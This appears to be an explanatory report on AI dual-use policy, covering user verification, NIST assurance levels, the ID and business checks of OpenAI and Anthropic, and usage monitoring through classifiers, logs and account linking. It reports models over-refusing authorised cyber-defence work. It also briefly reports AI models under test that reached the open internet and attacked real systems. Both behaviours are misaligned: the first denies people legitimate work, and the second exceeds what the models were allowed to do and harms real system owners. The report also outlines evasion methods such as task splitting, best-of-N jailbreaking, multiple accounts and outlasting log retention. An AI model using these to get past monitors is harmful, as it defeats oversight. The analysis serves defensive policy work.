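# User Verification and Usage Monitoring as the Basis of AI Dual-Use Policy

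## Dual-use requests and the advice to verify and monitor first

An AI dual-use policy is a company's set of rules for how its AI model should answer requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Such requests occur in biology and chemistry, and are especially common in cybersecurity, where defenders have to understand attacks to stop them.

A security researcher and a criminal can ask an AI model how to exploit a heap overflow in exactly the same words. The heap is memory that a program reserves in blocks as it runs. An overflow happens when the program writes more data into a block than the block can hold, and the excess spills into adjacent memory. Someone who controls the excess can sometimes overwrite values that the program depends on and make it run their own code. The researcher may want to know how serious the error is before the software's maker repairs it, while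 the criminal may want to break into machines that run the software.

The example comes from Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 article on refusal policy, the rules for which requests a model turns down. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, is a security firm that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It advises AI companies to start with two basic measures, checking who their users are and monitoring what they do, and to add finer rules once they have data to base them on.

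### The terms of the problem

Knowledge or a capability is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. In security work, this includes everyday tools. Defenders and attackers both use Wireshark, which records network traffic, and Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attack code, and only the operator's intention distinguishes the two uses. Wybitul (2025) gives the biological example of a scientist and a bioterrorist who might each ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise.

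The provider is the company that runs the model and sets the rules for its use. A customer normally reaches the model through an account, which holds that customer's requests and contact details. Many business customers use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive the answers. A single API account may therefore carry the requests of thousands of people whom the provider has never dealt with.

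Staff cannot read every request, so providers rely on classifiers, automatic systems that sort requests or answers by risk. A classifier, or a model that decides for itself whether to refuse, can make two kinds of error. A false positive treats a legitimate request or user as harmful, and a false negative treats a harmful one as legitimate. Irregular holds that every policy will produce some of both, and that a provider should weigh them openly against each other. Too many false positives drive away customers and delay defensive work, while too many false negatives let attackers through. In a later Irregular paper, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) note that defensive value builds up across a wide population of users, while a small fraction of attacks does a disproportionate share of the harm.

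*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found false positives among 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every team was authorised to do this work, yet the models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". They also refused more often when students stated their authorisation.

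Providers also cannot rely on what users say about themselves. Linder and colleagues compared two requests for identical actions that differed only in the preamble. Three leading models refused one and carried out the other. An attacker who learns this can rewrite the preamble. Attackers can also split a harmful task into pieces that look harmless. Irregular gives the example of a port scanner, which checks a network for ports that accept connections. It consists only of a script that counts through a list and code that connects to a given port.

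If a provider can tell so little from the wording of a request, it needs facts from outside the request. User verification is any check that ties an account to a real person or organisation, or to a fact about them. Usage monitoring means recording and analysing what accounts do with a model to find misuse. Together they form a baseline that a provider puts in place before adding any finer rules.

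The most demanding kind of verification is know your customer (KYC), a check of who a customer is and what they intend to do. The term comes from banking. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the Caribbean edition of an international standard against money laundering, requires a bank to verify the customer's identity from independent sources, find out who ultimately owns a corporate customer, and understand what the account is for. As part of the same duty, the bank must keep scrutinising transactions to see whether they fit what it knows of the customer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes similar vetting for people who want access to dual-use capabilities, alongside a written policy on which uses qualify.

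### Five responses and four signals

Much of Irregular's article argues against treating refusal as a yes-or-no matter. It lists five possible responses to a query, a word that it uses for anything from a chat message to a long task for an AI agent:

1. Allow it.
2. Allow it and monitor, watching either the queries or the user more generally.
3. Allow it after some verification, which can range from a phone number to full KYC.
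4. Refuse it and monitor.
5. Refuse it.

A provider that neither verifies nor monitors can use only the first and last options. The three in between let a provider postpone a final judgement. For example, it can grant provisional access and have staff review the account's behaviour later. Irregular recommends reviewing refused queries as well as allowed ones, which makes sense because a refusal may be a mistake and a refused attacker may rephrase the request and try again.

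Irregular proposes four signals for choosing among the responses. The first is the harmfulness of the query. Some dual-use requests are clearly more likely to serve one purpose than another. Code that applies non-standard encryption across large parts of a file system, for example, is usually meant for ransomware, which locks a victim's files for money, and seldom for privacy.

Technical complexity matters because it affects how much difference the model makes. Anyone can find what an undergraduate course teaches, so refusing to explain it prevents little harm and annoys many people. Expert knowledge is harder to find and useful to fewer people, most of whom work for known organisations that could pass a KYC check. Irregular therefore urges providers to require some form of verification for dual-use techniques above a certain level of complexity.

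User context covers the length of a user's history, the pattern of their activity and how their queries are changing. The remaining signal is timing, meaning what is happening in the world when the query arrives. A request to exploit a vulnerability that became public this morning is more worrying than a request to exploit one that most systems patched years ago. Irregular suggests that a provider might reasonably refuse to write attack scripts for flaws that have only just become public and allow them for older ones.

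The article gives no formula for turning signals into responses. For the heap overflow, a provider might reasonably arrive at something like this, comparing an account opened today with one that has a long record of defensive research:

| Request | New account | Long-standing account |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how a heap overflow can give an attacker control of a program | Allow | Allow |
| Write a working exploit for an old flaw that most systems have patched | Allow after verification | Allow and monitor, if the account has already passed a check |
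| Write a working exploit for a flaw made public this week | Refuse and monitor | Refuse and monitor, or allow after full KYC |

Harmfulness, complexity and timing depend on the request, so the two accounts in each row differ only in user context. User context makes no difference in the top row, because textbooks already answer the question, but it largely determines the response in the middle row. In the bottom row, timing outweighs user context, because a good record does not change how many machines are still unpatched. A provider that has no accounts or keeps no history cannot tell the two kinds of user apart, so it has to give everyone the same answer to a given request.

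Companies have since built graded access programmes along these lines. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, the company blocks vulnerability exploitation by default on some models and runs a verification programme that security professionals can apply to.

### What Irregular recommends

In its conclusion, Irregular doubts that any one policy will suit all organisations, because they differ in their needs, resources and tolerance for risk. But it thinks basic user verification and usage monitoring are useful in most settings. It says they "usually provide fundamental protection" while leaving room for legitimate use, and can serve as the foundation of most organisations' dual-use policies. This holds only if the organisation puts them in place practically and "without impeding core business operations".

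The condition matters more than its position at the end of a sentence suggests. The core business of a company that sells access to a model consists largely of other people's ordinary work, so a check that drives off honest customers fails the condition even if it also stops criminals. Banking rules make a comparable allowance. Under CFATF's text, countries may let a bank finish verifying a customer after opening the account if this is essential "not to interrupt the normal conduct of business" and the bank manages the risk in the meantime.

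In general, Irregular recommends putting basic monitoring in place first, then gathering data on usage patterns and outcomes, and then gradually adding more advanced mechanisms according to "observed needs and effectiveness". This passage mentions only monitoring. Verification comes up in the earlier statement about foundations and in the advice on complex techniques. The passages are consistent if basic verification means something light, such as a phone number at sign-up, with stricter checks added later where the data show a need. The article does not state this explicitly, and a provider could also read it as advice to monitor first and verify second.

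The US government has given similar advice. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, says that harmful and harmless cyber tasks look much alike to someone who knows nothing of the user's intent or authorisation. For models offered through an API, it suggests requiring user accounts and monitoring patterns of use over longer periods, so that the provider can identify and block attackers. It also advises developers to collect usage information to understand misuse better and improve later releases. The draft is more cautious than Irregular about what this achieves, and warns that monitoring, like refusal, may have trouble telling misuse from security research.

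### Three claims in one recommendation

Irregular's recommendation combines three claims, and any of them could fail while the others held.

One claim is that a provider with both baseline measures suffers less misuse than it would without them. "Fundamental protection" could mean that the two measures stop a large share of misuse by themselves, or only that other safeguards depend on them. The second reading fits the article better, since Irregular also recommends filtering by complexity. It is also harder to test, because the benefit then depends on what the provider builds afterwards. A test of either reading would have to account for false negatives, which are difficult to count because an undetected attacker looks like a legitimate customer in the records.

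Whether providers can run the measures unobtrusively is a separate question. Irregular states this as a condition, and its advice is useful in practice only if providers can meet it. The relevant evidence is ordinary operational data, such as how long a check takes, how many honest applicants give up or fail, and how often monitoring interrupts legitimate work.

The last claim is that the baseline yields useful data. The whole sequence of steps depends on this, because records that do not help a provider tell good use from bad cannot guide the finer mechanisms. Irregular met this problem in its own work in 2026, when some of the AI models it was testing reached the open internet and attacked real systems. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why the episodes were hard to spot. The logs were full of attacks that the models were supposed to carry out, and most existing classifiers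 flagged those too, while the real incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Ordinary customer traffic contains far less attack activity than such tests do, but a provider with many penetration testers among its customers (people whom organisations pay to attack their own systems) would still face a milder form of the same problem.

Irregular supports none of the three claims with measurements. The 2024 article contains no refusal rates, no counts of misuse before and after a provider introduced the measures, and no comparison between providers. Instead, Irregular describes verification and monitoring as established methods and reasons about why they should help. That is a respectable basis for advice in a young field, but it leaves the size of the benefit unknown. The U.S. AI Safety Institute agrees with the advice but does not resolve this uncertainty, since it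 writes in its draft that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real conditions.

Irregular also has a commercial interest in the subject. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired the firm to test how people might misuse their models. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes joint work with the same companies and with the British government, $80 million in funding, and annual revenue in the millions. Working closely with providers gives Irregular a good view of what they can operate. But these clients would also bear the cost of stricter advice, and they would welcome an incremental policy that spares their core business. Nothing in the article suggests bad faith, but its optimism about cost deserves more checking than its account of the problem, which researchers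 and government bodies have described independently.

In the firm's later research, Linder and colleagues instead worked out in detail how to judge a request by its technical content, using ratings from security experts. The UK AI Security Institute provided part of their funding. They left out the user's history, and partly for that reason called their method "necessary but not sufficient". They listed access tiers based on verification as future work.

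## What verifying a user establishes

Suppose that someone opens an account with a provider, gives a name, and says that they test the security of hospital networks for a consulting firm. "Verifying" this user could mean establishing any of five facts:

- Uniqueness: the account is not one of many that the same person holds.
- Identity: the name belongs to a real person, and the applicant is that person.
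- Affiliation: the consulting firm exists, and the applicant works for it.
- Purpose: the applicant means to test hospital networks with permission, not to attack them.
- Authentication: whoever logs in next month is the person whom the provider checked today.

Verifying one fact about a user may leave others unknown. A valid passport can confirm who someone is without showing whether they have a job, hold other accounts, or intend to break into a hospital's computer network.

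### The NIST assurance levels

Identity has the most exact vocabulary of the five because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines its terms in guidance for federal agencies and the firms that check identities. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) defines identity proofing as linking the user of an online service to a real-life person with a stated degree of confidence. The checker collects documents and personal details to single out one individual, confirms that they are genuine and accurate, and then confirms that they belong to the applicant. NIST calls only the last step "verification", but AI companies use the word for the whole process.

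The NIST (2025) guidelines cover only people, so they have no assurance level for a company. They also don't address whether a person is suitable for a service or entitled to it, so what the person wants to use the service for is out of scope. They set separate assurance levels for identity proofing and for authentication, or logging in.

For identity proofing, NIST defines three identity assurance levels (IALs) and a category beneath them:

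- No identity proofing: the service need not link the applicant to any real person.
- IAL1: the applicant presents one piece of evidence, and the service checks the core details, including a government identifier, against an authoritative or credible source. The applicant then shows that the evidence is theirs, for example by returning a code that the service sends to an address tied to it. Comparing faces is optional.
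- IAL2: the applicant presents stronger evidence, usually two pieces, and proves ownership of all of it. NIST designed this level to resist stolen documents, basic forgeries and deception.
- IAL3: the applicant attends an on-site session with a trained agent, who also records at least one biometric, a bodily measurement such as a fingerprint or a face scan.

### From an email address to a professional credential

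Providers can choose among many checks. The table runs from the lightest to the most demanding.

| Check | What it proves | What it costs the user | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Control of an inbox | Seconds | Anyone can open more inboxes free of charge |
| Phone number | Control of a number that receives a code | Seconds, and the number itself | People can buy or rent extra numbers |
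| Payment card | Control of a card account | A billing name and usually a charge | Stolen and prepaid cards |
| Government ID with a live selfie | A person who resembles the portrait holds what looks like a genuine document | A few minutes, an ID number and an image of the face | Stolen or forged documents, fake video, a real person acting for someone else |
| Business registration | An organisation exists in official records, and somebody may act for it | Company documents and a registration or tax number | Shell companies, and real companies with careless or dishonest staff |
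| Professional credential | An outside body judged the holder qualified or authorised | Little for those who have one, perhaps years for those who do not | Qualified people can do harm, and some countries issue no equivalent |

In NIST's terms, a provider that collects an email address, a phone number and a payment card has done no identity proofing if it has compared none of them with evidence of who the applicant is. A code sent to a phone can form part of an IAL1 check, but only if the provider has already tied that phone number to the applicant's evidence. These light checks barely burden a person who wants one account, but someone who wants a thousand has to find a thousand numbers or cards. Networks of fraudulent accounts exist, so some operators are evidently willing to do that.

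A government ID with a selfie is the lightest check in the table that establishes identity with any confidence, but it may rank lower on NIST's scale than users expect. NIST grades evidence as fair, strong or superior. Evidence is superior only if the checker can confirm its contents cryptographically, as with the signed data on a passport's chip. A photograph of the same passport is strong at best. IAL2 requires either one superior piece of evidence or two lesser pieces, at least one of them strong. A provider that checks only a photograph of one document and a selfie therefore reaches IAL1 at most. On their help pages, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims a NIST level for its check.

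The selfie is meant to catch people who present someone else's document. Attackers have responded with injection, using software to send the checker a generated video instead of the camera's picture. NIST considers every kind of remote proofing vulnerable to this in some way. It tells checkers to look for virtual cameras and, in live video sessions, to make unpredictable requests, such as asking applicants to pass an object in front of their face. It says these defences do not cover every case.

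Deception is harder to catch. In one of NIST's examples, a job seeker sends identity documents to an attacker posing as an employer. If the attacker also persuades the victim to take the selfie, the document is genuine and the face matches, but the attacker controls the resulting account.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, puts the one-time cost of identity services to providers at under $2 per user and recommends them for material of moderate risk. The benefits the paper names are modest: a trail for investigators to follow after an incident, and some deterrence beforehand. For the riskiest material in biology, Wybitul would require credentials such as government certification to handle dangerous pathogens. Such a credential is better evidence of a legitimate purpose because another body has already examined the holder's work, but it still cannot show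 what the holder intends to do with a particular answer.

### OpenAI's organisation verification

OpenAI began verifying the organisations that use its API in April 2025. An applicant needed a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*. OpenAI said that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies, and that it wanted to reduce unsafe use while still offering advanced capabilities to developers in general.

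Despite its name, the check mainly verified one person, who then stood for everyone using the organisation's account. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that individual users remained unverified and called the measure a "baby step". The 90-day rule also only loosely limited each person to one organisation, since someone could use the same passport to verify about four organisations a year.

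The rules were stricter by late 2026. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now separates business verification from identity verification, and a product may require either or both. Advertisers, for instance, need only business verification.

For business verification, an organisation gives OpenAI its legal name and address exactly as they appear in official records. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, company documents, and proof that the applicant has authority to act for the organisation. It asks for accurate information about the organisation's activities or its intended use of OpenAI's services, and may screen the applicant for compliance and other risks. This process is close to banks' KYC checks. The applicant supplies the statement of intended use, so how well it establishes purpose depends on whether other records support or contradict it.

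OpenAI now lets each person verify one account or organisation, and its rules no longer include the 90-day interval. Anyone who tries to verify more than one may lose access. OpenAI does not explain how it recognises a person who returns with a different document. NIST advises services that allow several accounts per person to link them by government identifier or by shared details such as name and date of birth, which would catch someone who used a passport once and a driving licence the next time.

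OpenAI requires applicants to provide an original, unexpired physical document with a portrait, and may also require a selfie. It accepts passports, driving licences, national identity cards, residence permits and employment authorisation cards. It refuses student cards, company badges, photocopies, scans and all digital IDs, including mobile driving licences. Refusing mobile driving licences is curious, because NIST allows an applicant to prove ownership of evidence with one even at IAL3.

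An applicant who fails verification cannot obtain a manual override or learn the details of the decision. They can retry or appeal only if OpenAI offers this in its notice, but they keep whatever access they already had. Approval for one product may not carry over to another.

### Anthropic's ID and selfie checks

Anthropic introduced ID checks for its Claude chatbot in April 2026. No other major chatbot had such checks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude*. An outside firm, Persona Identities, carries out the checks.

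Most Claude users never see a request to verify their identity. Anthropic said in the launch version of its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, that it was introducing verification for "a few use cases". A request might appear when someone tried to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Anthropic did not name the capabilities. A user who received a request had to photograph a physical ID and perhaps take a live selfie. The company said this typically took under five minutes. Users could try several times and then ask Anthropic's staff for help.

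Persona collects and holds the images of the user's ID and face. Anthropic sets the rules for their use and can view the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy the images to its own systems. Anthropic also promised not to train models on the data. It said Persona must delete the data within time limits that Anthropic sets, but the help page does not give those limits.

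Anthropic published a new privacy policy on 8 June 2026, and it took effect on 8 July. The change drew far more attention than the launch of the checks had two months earlier. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* states that the new policy covers only the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max). The policy added a formal account of the data involved in the checks. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* lists an image of the ID with its number and the holder's date of birth, a photo or video of the face, the outcome of the check, and "facial geometry templates", which are measurements that let software match one picture of a face to another. The launch page had mentioned the ID and the selfie but not the templates.

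Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said that the requirement applied to a "small subset of users", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. These were people whose accounts Anthropic had flagged for possible violations but had not banned, and the check gave them a way to appeal. The help page describes a broader group because it also mentions access to certain capabilities, but neither description includes the number of users affected.

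When a user appeals a flagged request by passing an ID check, the check can show that they are willing to be identified and, if Anthropic compares records, that they are not someone it has already banned. This is an odd form of appeal because it cannot show whether the request was harmful. It may still be worth offering, since an attacker using a false name has more to lose from the check than a researcher whom a classifier misjudged.

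Anthropic later extended the process to organisations. A newer version of its *Identity verification on Claude* asks anyone verifying for an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number, along with their own ID. It also tells applicants to have a phone with a camera, whereas the launch version allowed a computer with a webcam.

### When a verified account misleads

A thief who takes over a verified account also gets its verified status. Litan raised this problem when OpenAI's checks began, noting that criminals break into a machine as it logs in and hijack the credential. A better identity check would not help, because the check happens before the theft. API accounts are especially exposed because a customer's software identifies itself with a key, a secret string that works for anyone who copies it.

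Stronger authentication can help keep other people out of a verified user's account. NIST requires at least the middle of its three authentication levels for accounts that contain personal information. A provider can also ask for a new selfie before a sensitive action, or require a hardware security key, a small device that the user must have at hand to log in. These measures work poorly when the owner has sold or lent the account, because the owner can help the new user pass each check and has no reason to report a theft.

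A verified person may also have had bad intentions from the start. In that case the identity check has worked, and the provider knows who is misusing its model. Whether this prevents any harm depends on the person. Knowing that investigators could trace a request to them may deter someone with a career to protect. A hacker whose own government shelters them has much less to fear, as does an attacker who does not expect to survive. Even a false declared purpose is useful, because the provider can compare it with what the account is later used for. For example, an account that belongs to a hospital's security contractor but is used mostly on the control systems of power stations deserves a closer look.

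A provider can verify the company behind an app built on its model, but not the people who use the app. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* reflects this division by treating the commercial customer, not Anthropic, as the controller of personal data in apps that run on Claude. The June 2026 rules on verification data exclude commercial services for the same reason. OpenAI encourages developers to know their own customers, but a developer who asks only for an email address provides only the lowest level of verification in the table. To learn more, a provider has to require checks by contract or judge the app as a whole by the traffic it sends.

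### The order against foreign nationals

In June 2026 the US government made access to two AI models depend on users' nationality, which ordinary verification does not establish. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 12 June Anthropic received a Commerce Department order, issued under export controls, to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Officials had learned of a way around the safeguards on Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic considered the method narrow and the response excessive.

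Late that evening, Anthropic complied with the order by disabling both models for everyone. The order concerned only foreign nationals and, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, did not require a general shutdown.

A natural explanation is that Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, but the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) does not say so. It says that the "net effect" of the order was that Anthropic had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance", and it does not mention nationality checks or any attempt to sort users. One news report, *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), does attribute a similar claim to the company, that it had no practical way to enforce the restriction selectively. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI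 Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that Anthropic withdrew the models "rather than attempting to segment access by nationality", but does not say whether an attempt could have succeeded.

Still, Anthropic very likely could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals. It had a few hours at most, and by its own account one of the models had reached hundreds of millions of people. It had asked for ID in only a few use cases. Even a completed check might not have established a user's citizenship, because driving licences in most US states do not show it and foreigners on visas can obtain them, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* explains. A passport does show nationality, but Anthropic let users choose which document to submit.

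Business traffic was a further obstacle. Greenberg Traurig notes that compliance could cover company tools and automated agents that send requests through the API, as well as people who log in directly. To enforce the order on those requests, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' employees, and perhaps of its customers' customers.

So it is reasonable to infer that Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not separate foreign nationals from US citizens in time. In its statement, the company gave compliance as the reason but did not explain what made partial compliance impossible. Legal caution may also have played a part, since a filter that missed some foreign users would have left Anthropic in breach of the order.

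Two weeks later the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for what Anthropic called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Fable 5, the version for the general public, stayed offline longer. A short list of known organisations is much easier to check than a mass market, though the government's approval mattered at least as much here as any check Anthropic could run.

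The new privacy policy appeared in the same month as the order, and some observers connected the two. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggested that Anthropic might want ID checks to bring the blocked models back. Shihipar denied any link, and the dates support him, since Anthropic had started the checks in April and published the policy on 8 June, four days before the order arrived.

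### Biometric data, anonymity and missing documents

The most concrete objection to ID checks is that face data can leak, and people can't change their face as they would a password. Persona's record has added to the worry. Gizmodo reports that researchers found it had been comparing users' biometric data with government watchlists. In a separate incident, about 2,500 files were found accessible on a server authorised for US government use, although The Next Web notes that nobody has fully described how sensitive they were. The chat service Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but dropped it after users objected.

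Illinois imposes penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation on companies that collect facial geometry without proper consent, and Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a case under that statute. European law places biometric data in a special category with stricter rules. The technology lawyer Tanya Chib, quoted by PPC Land, argues that consent under European law is valid only if refusing carries no detriment, and that Anthropic's policy does not say what happens to those who refuse. Her point is strongest for flagged users, whose consent is hardly free if refusing a face scan means a restricted or closed account. The policy names other legal grounds, including legitimate interests and legal obligation, but it relies specifically on consent for the biometric check.

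Anthropic replies that it asks for the minimum, that Persona encrypts the data and may use it only for verification and fraud prevention, and that the images stay off Anthropic's own systems. These promises limit misuse, but images of passports and faces are still stored. Anthropic already uses a less intrusive design for age checks. According to its *Age assurance on Claude*, a different firm, Yoti, deletes the selfie and documents as soon as it has checked the user's age and returns only a pass or a fail.

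How much data a provider can justify keeping depends on which of the five facts it wants to establish. An age check has a yes-or-no result, and nobody needs the evidence once Yoti has given that result. A provider that wants to help investigators after an attack must ensure that somebody keeps the user's name. One that only wants to limit each person to a single account could keep much less, such as a coded form of the document number that reveals nothing by itself but would match if the same document were used again.

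A second objection is that some people would stop asking chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble and politics if their passport were attached to the conversation. Wybitul, who favours access controls, accepts that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and logging methods that hide individuals' identities. PPC Land reports that Anthropic separates flagged content from the user's ID but can reconnect the two to enforce its rules. Verification cannot make users accountable without some such link, so a provider cannot promise both complete anonymity and accountability for the same conversation.

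A provider can limit how many conversations verification affects. Wybitul argues that a provider may demand verification only for requests that it would otherwise refuse. Nobody is then worse off, because a user who declines gets the same refusal as before. OpenAI's rule that unsuccessful applicants keep their existing access follows a similar logic. The argument no longer holds once a provider requires ID for requests that it used to allow, which is the step that worries critics who fear a gradual spread of ID checks across the internet. Wybitul acknowledges that this step burdens legitimate users but thinks it is justified in some fields, including pathogen biology.

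People who lack the right documents may be willing to identify themselves but unable to. NIST lists many groups that may need help, including homeless people, disaster victims, older people, people with disabilities and victims of identity theft. It recommends two remedies. One is a trusted referee, a trained person who can weigh unusual evidence and approve an applicant whom the standard process would reject. The other is an applicant reference, someone who vouches for the applicant after passing their own identity check.

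AI companies offer less than NIST advises. OpenAI requires a document from a supported country and rules out manual overrides. Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries and has staff review failed cases, which is closer to NIST's advice, but it does not say what they will accept from someone with no photo ID. Requiring professional credentials can also exclude capable researchers in countries that issue no equivalent certificate. Wybitul proposes that providers work with regional authorities and manually approve such researchers in the meantime.

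Exceptions create another risk, because an attacker who cannot forge a passport may try to win a referee's sympathy with a false story. NIST's approach is to train referees to recognise forged documents and signs of coercion, and to record why each exception arose and what the referee decided. This takes staff time that automated checks were meant to save, so a company with hundreds of millions of users can afford it only if few of them ever have to prove who they are.

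## How usage monitoring works

Usage monitoring means keeping and analysing records of an account's activity. It covers the period after the identity check, which usually happens once and can't show what the person does later.

Real-time blocking is separate from usage monitoring, although the two often use the same classifiers. A blocking system checks a request or an answer while the user waits and stops it if it looks too dangerous. It doesn't need to keep a record afterward, but monitoring does, because it compares an account's current activity with its past activity. The terms aren't standardized, and OpenAI calls its blocking system a "monitor".

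The difference between checking single interactions and checking patterns across them matters most for customers with zero data retention, an agreement that the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually. Such a system can stop a dangerous answer but cannot detect a harmful project spread across many answers that each look harmless.

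A provider can look for misuse in single requests, in whole accounts, or in groups of accounts that seem to belong together. Each wider view requires more data and exposes misuse that the narrower one misses.

### Scoring a single request

OpenAI described its method in the July 2026 system card (a public report on abilities and safeguards) for GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. A fast classifier first checks only whether a conversation involves biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the content goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to apply a written list of threats. The reasoner assigns each answer to a threat category, if one applies, and blocks high-risk answers. This division keeps costs down because the more expensive model doesn't have to process the many conversations about other topics.

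For higher-risk uses of Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check determines whether it can continue. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, tested similar classifiers for detecting cyber misuse in user inputs. These worked well alongside classifiers that read only the text, but both kinds had trouble with traffic unlike their training data.

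The provider needs the text of a request only while the classifier is scoring it. A chat request normally includes the earlier messages of the conversation, so the classifier can sometimes catch a task that the user has split across several messages. It cannot connect separate conversations. If a user requests a port scanner in one conversation on Monday and a password-guessing script in another on Thursday, the classifier scores each request separately, and both scores may be low.

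Scoring becomes monitoring when the provider keeps the result.

### Adding up an account's behaviour

The simplest way to monitor an account is to count its high-risk verdicts. The provider stores each verdict with the account's name and the time, and acts when the count within some period passes a threshold. A fuller method is to review the stored prompts and answers to see what the user was working towards.

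Usage monitoring can expose some attacks just by counting similar requests from the same account. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Hundreds of variations from one account are hard to explain innocently, even though each one alone looks like any other refused request.

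Reading the stored text can also show that an account's work has drifted from its declared purpose. OpenAI looks for repeated attempts to chain exploits, large-scale vulnerability research, and repeated efforts to get practical biological help that its policy forbids. In its threat model, the company expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about one bad answer slipping through than about persistent probing. It also estimates that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model.

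The two methods need different data. A count needs only the classifier's verdicts. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that even customers with zero data retention can lose access after passing certain thresholds of suspicious activity, which implies that OpenAI keeps some tally after the text is gone. But the provider needs the text to check whether the verdicts were correct or to find patterns that the classifier was not built to detect.

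By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days, or longer if needed to comply with the law or to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Anthropic also introduced a 30-day retention requirement for its most capable models in June 2026, but dropped it within three months after business customers objected, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports. Anthropic keeps flagged material much longer, storing the inputs and outputs of a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The same periods apply to its commercial customers.

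Patient attackers could exploit these retention periods. If someone spaces the parts of a project more than a month apart and never triggers a flag, a 30-day log could lose the record of each part before the next one is added.

OpenAI has also designed a way to analyse patterns without letting its staff read the text. In Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August 2026, the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer's keys can decrypt. Automated systems examine related interactions together and send OpenAI only the category and severity of any problem. This method still requires a stored record of the text.

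### Linking accounts

An attacker who knows that providers count flags can open several accounts and keep each one below the threshold. To catch this, a provider compares accounts on features that are inconvenient to change: the payment card, the servers or network addresses that requests come from, the hours of activity, and the wording of the prompts. If several accounts match closely enough, the provider can analyse their combined history as one user's.

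Linking requests and accounts reveals organised campaigns. Anthropic names state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as patterns that its classifiers can detect only by analysing many requests together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a user who combines individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful workflow. Providers also use linking to enforce bans. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it may ban a user's other accounts and try to detect new ones.

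The necessary data are mostly billing details, sign-in records and network logs, which help show who and where users are but reveal little about what they asked. Providers also have to keep these data longer than prompts, because they can only recognise a banned user who returns after a year if they still have data from the old account to compare with the new one.

Linking adds a source of error that the narrower methods do not have. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that accounts, timing and routing are useful but imperfect signals, and that merging unrelated harmless requests can make them look harmful and cause false blocks. For example, everyone at a university may share a few network addresses, and a class working on the same security exercise will send similar prompts at the same time. A careful attacker can avoid being linked by using separate payment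 cards and servers.

### From a flag to a loss of access

A flag is a signal that a request or an account needs attention. What follows varies by company and product, and OpenAI has published the most specific account. In the safety checks that it introduced with GPT-5, OpenAI describes these stages:

1. A classifier sorts each request by level of risk.
2. If a user may be violating the rules, OpenAI may delay a streamed answer (one that appears word by word) while it runs more checks. If the answer passes, the text begins to appear. If it fails, the user gets nothing.
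3. If a customer's organisation repeatedly reaches high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
4. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

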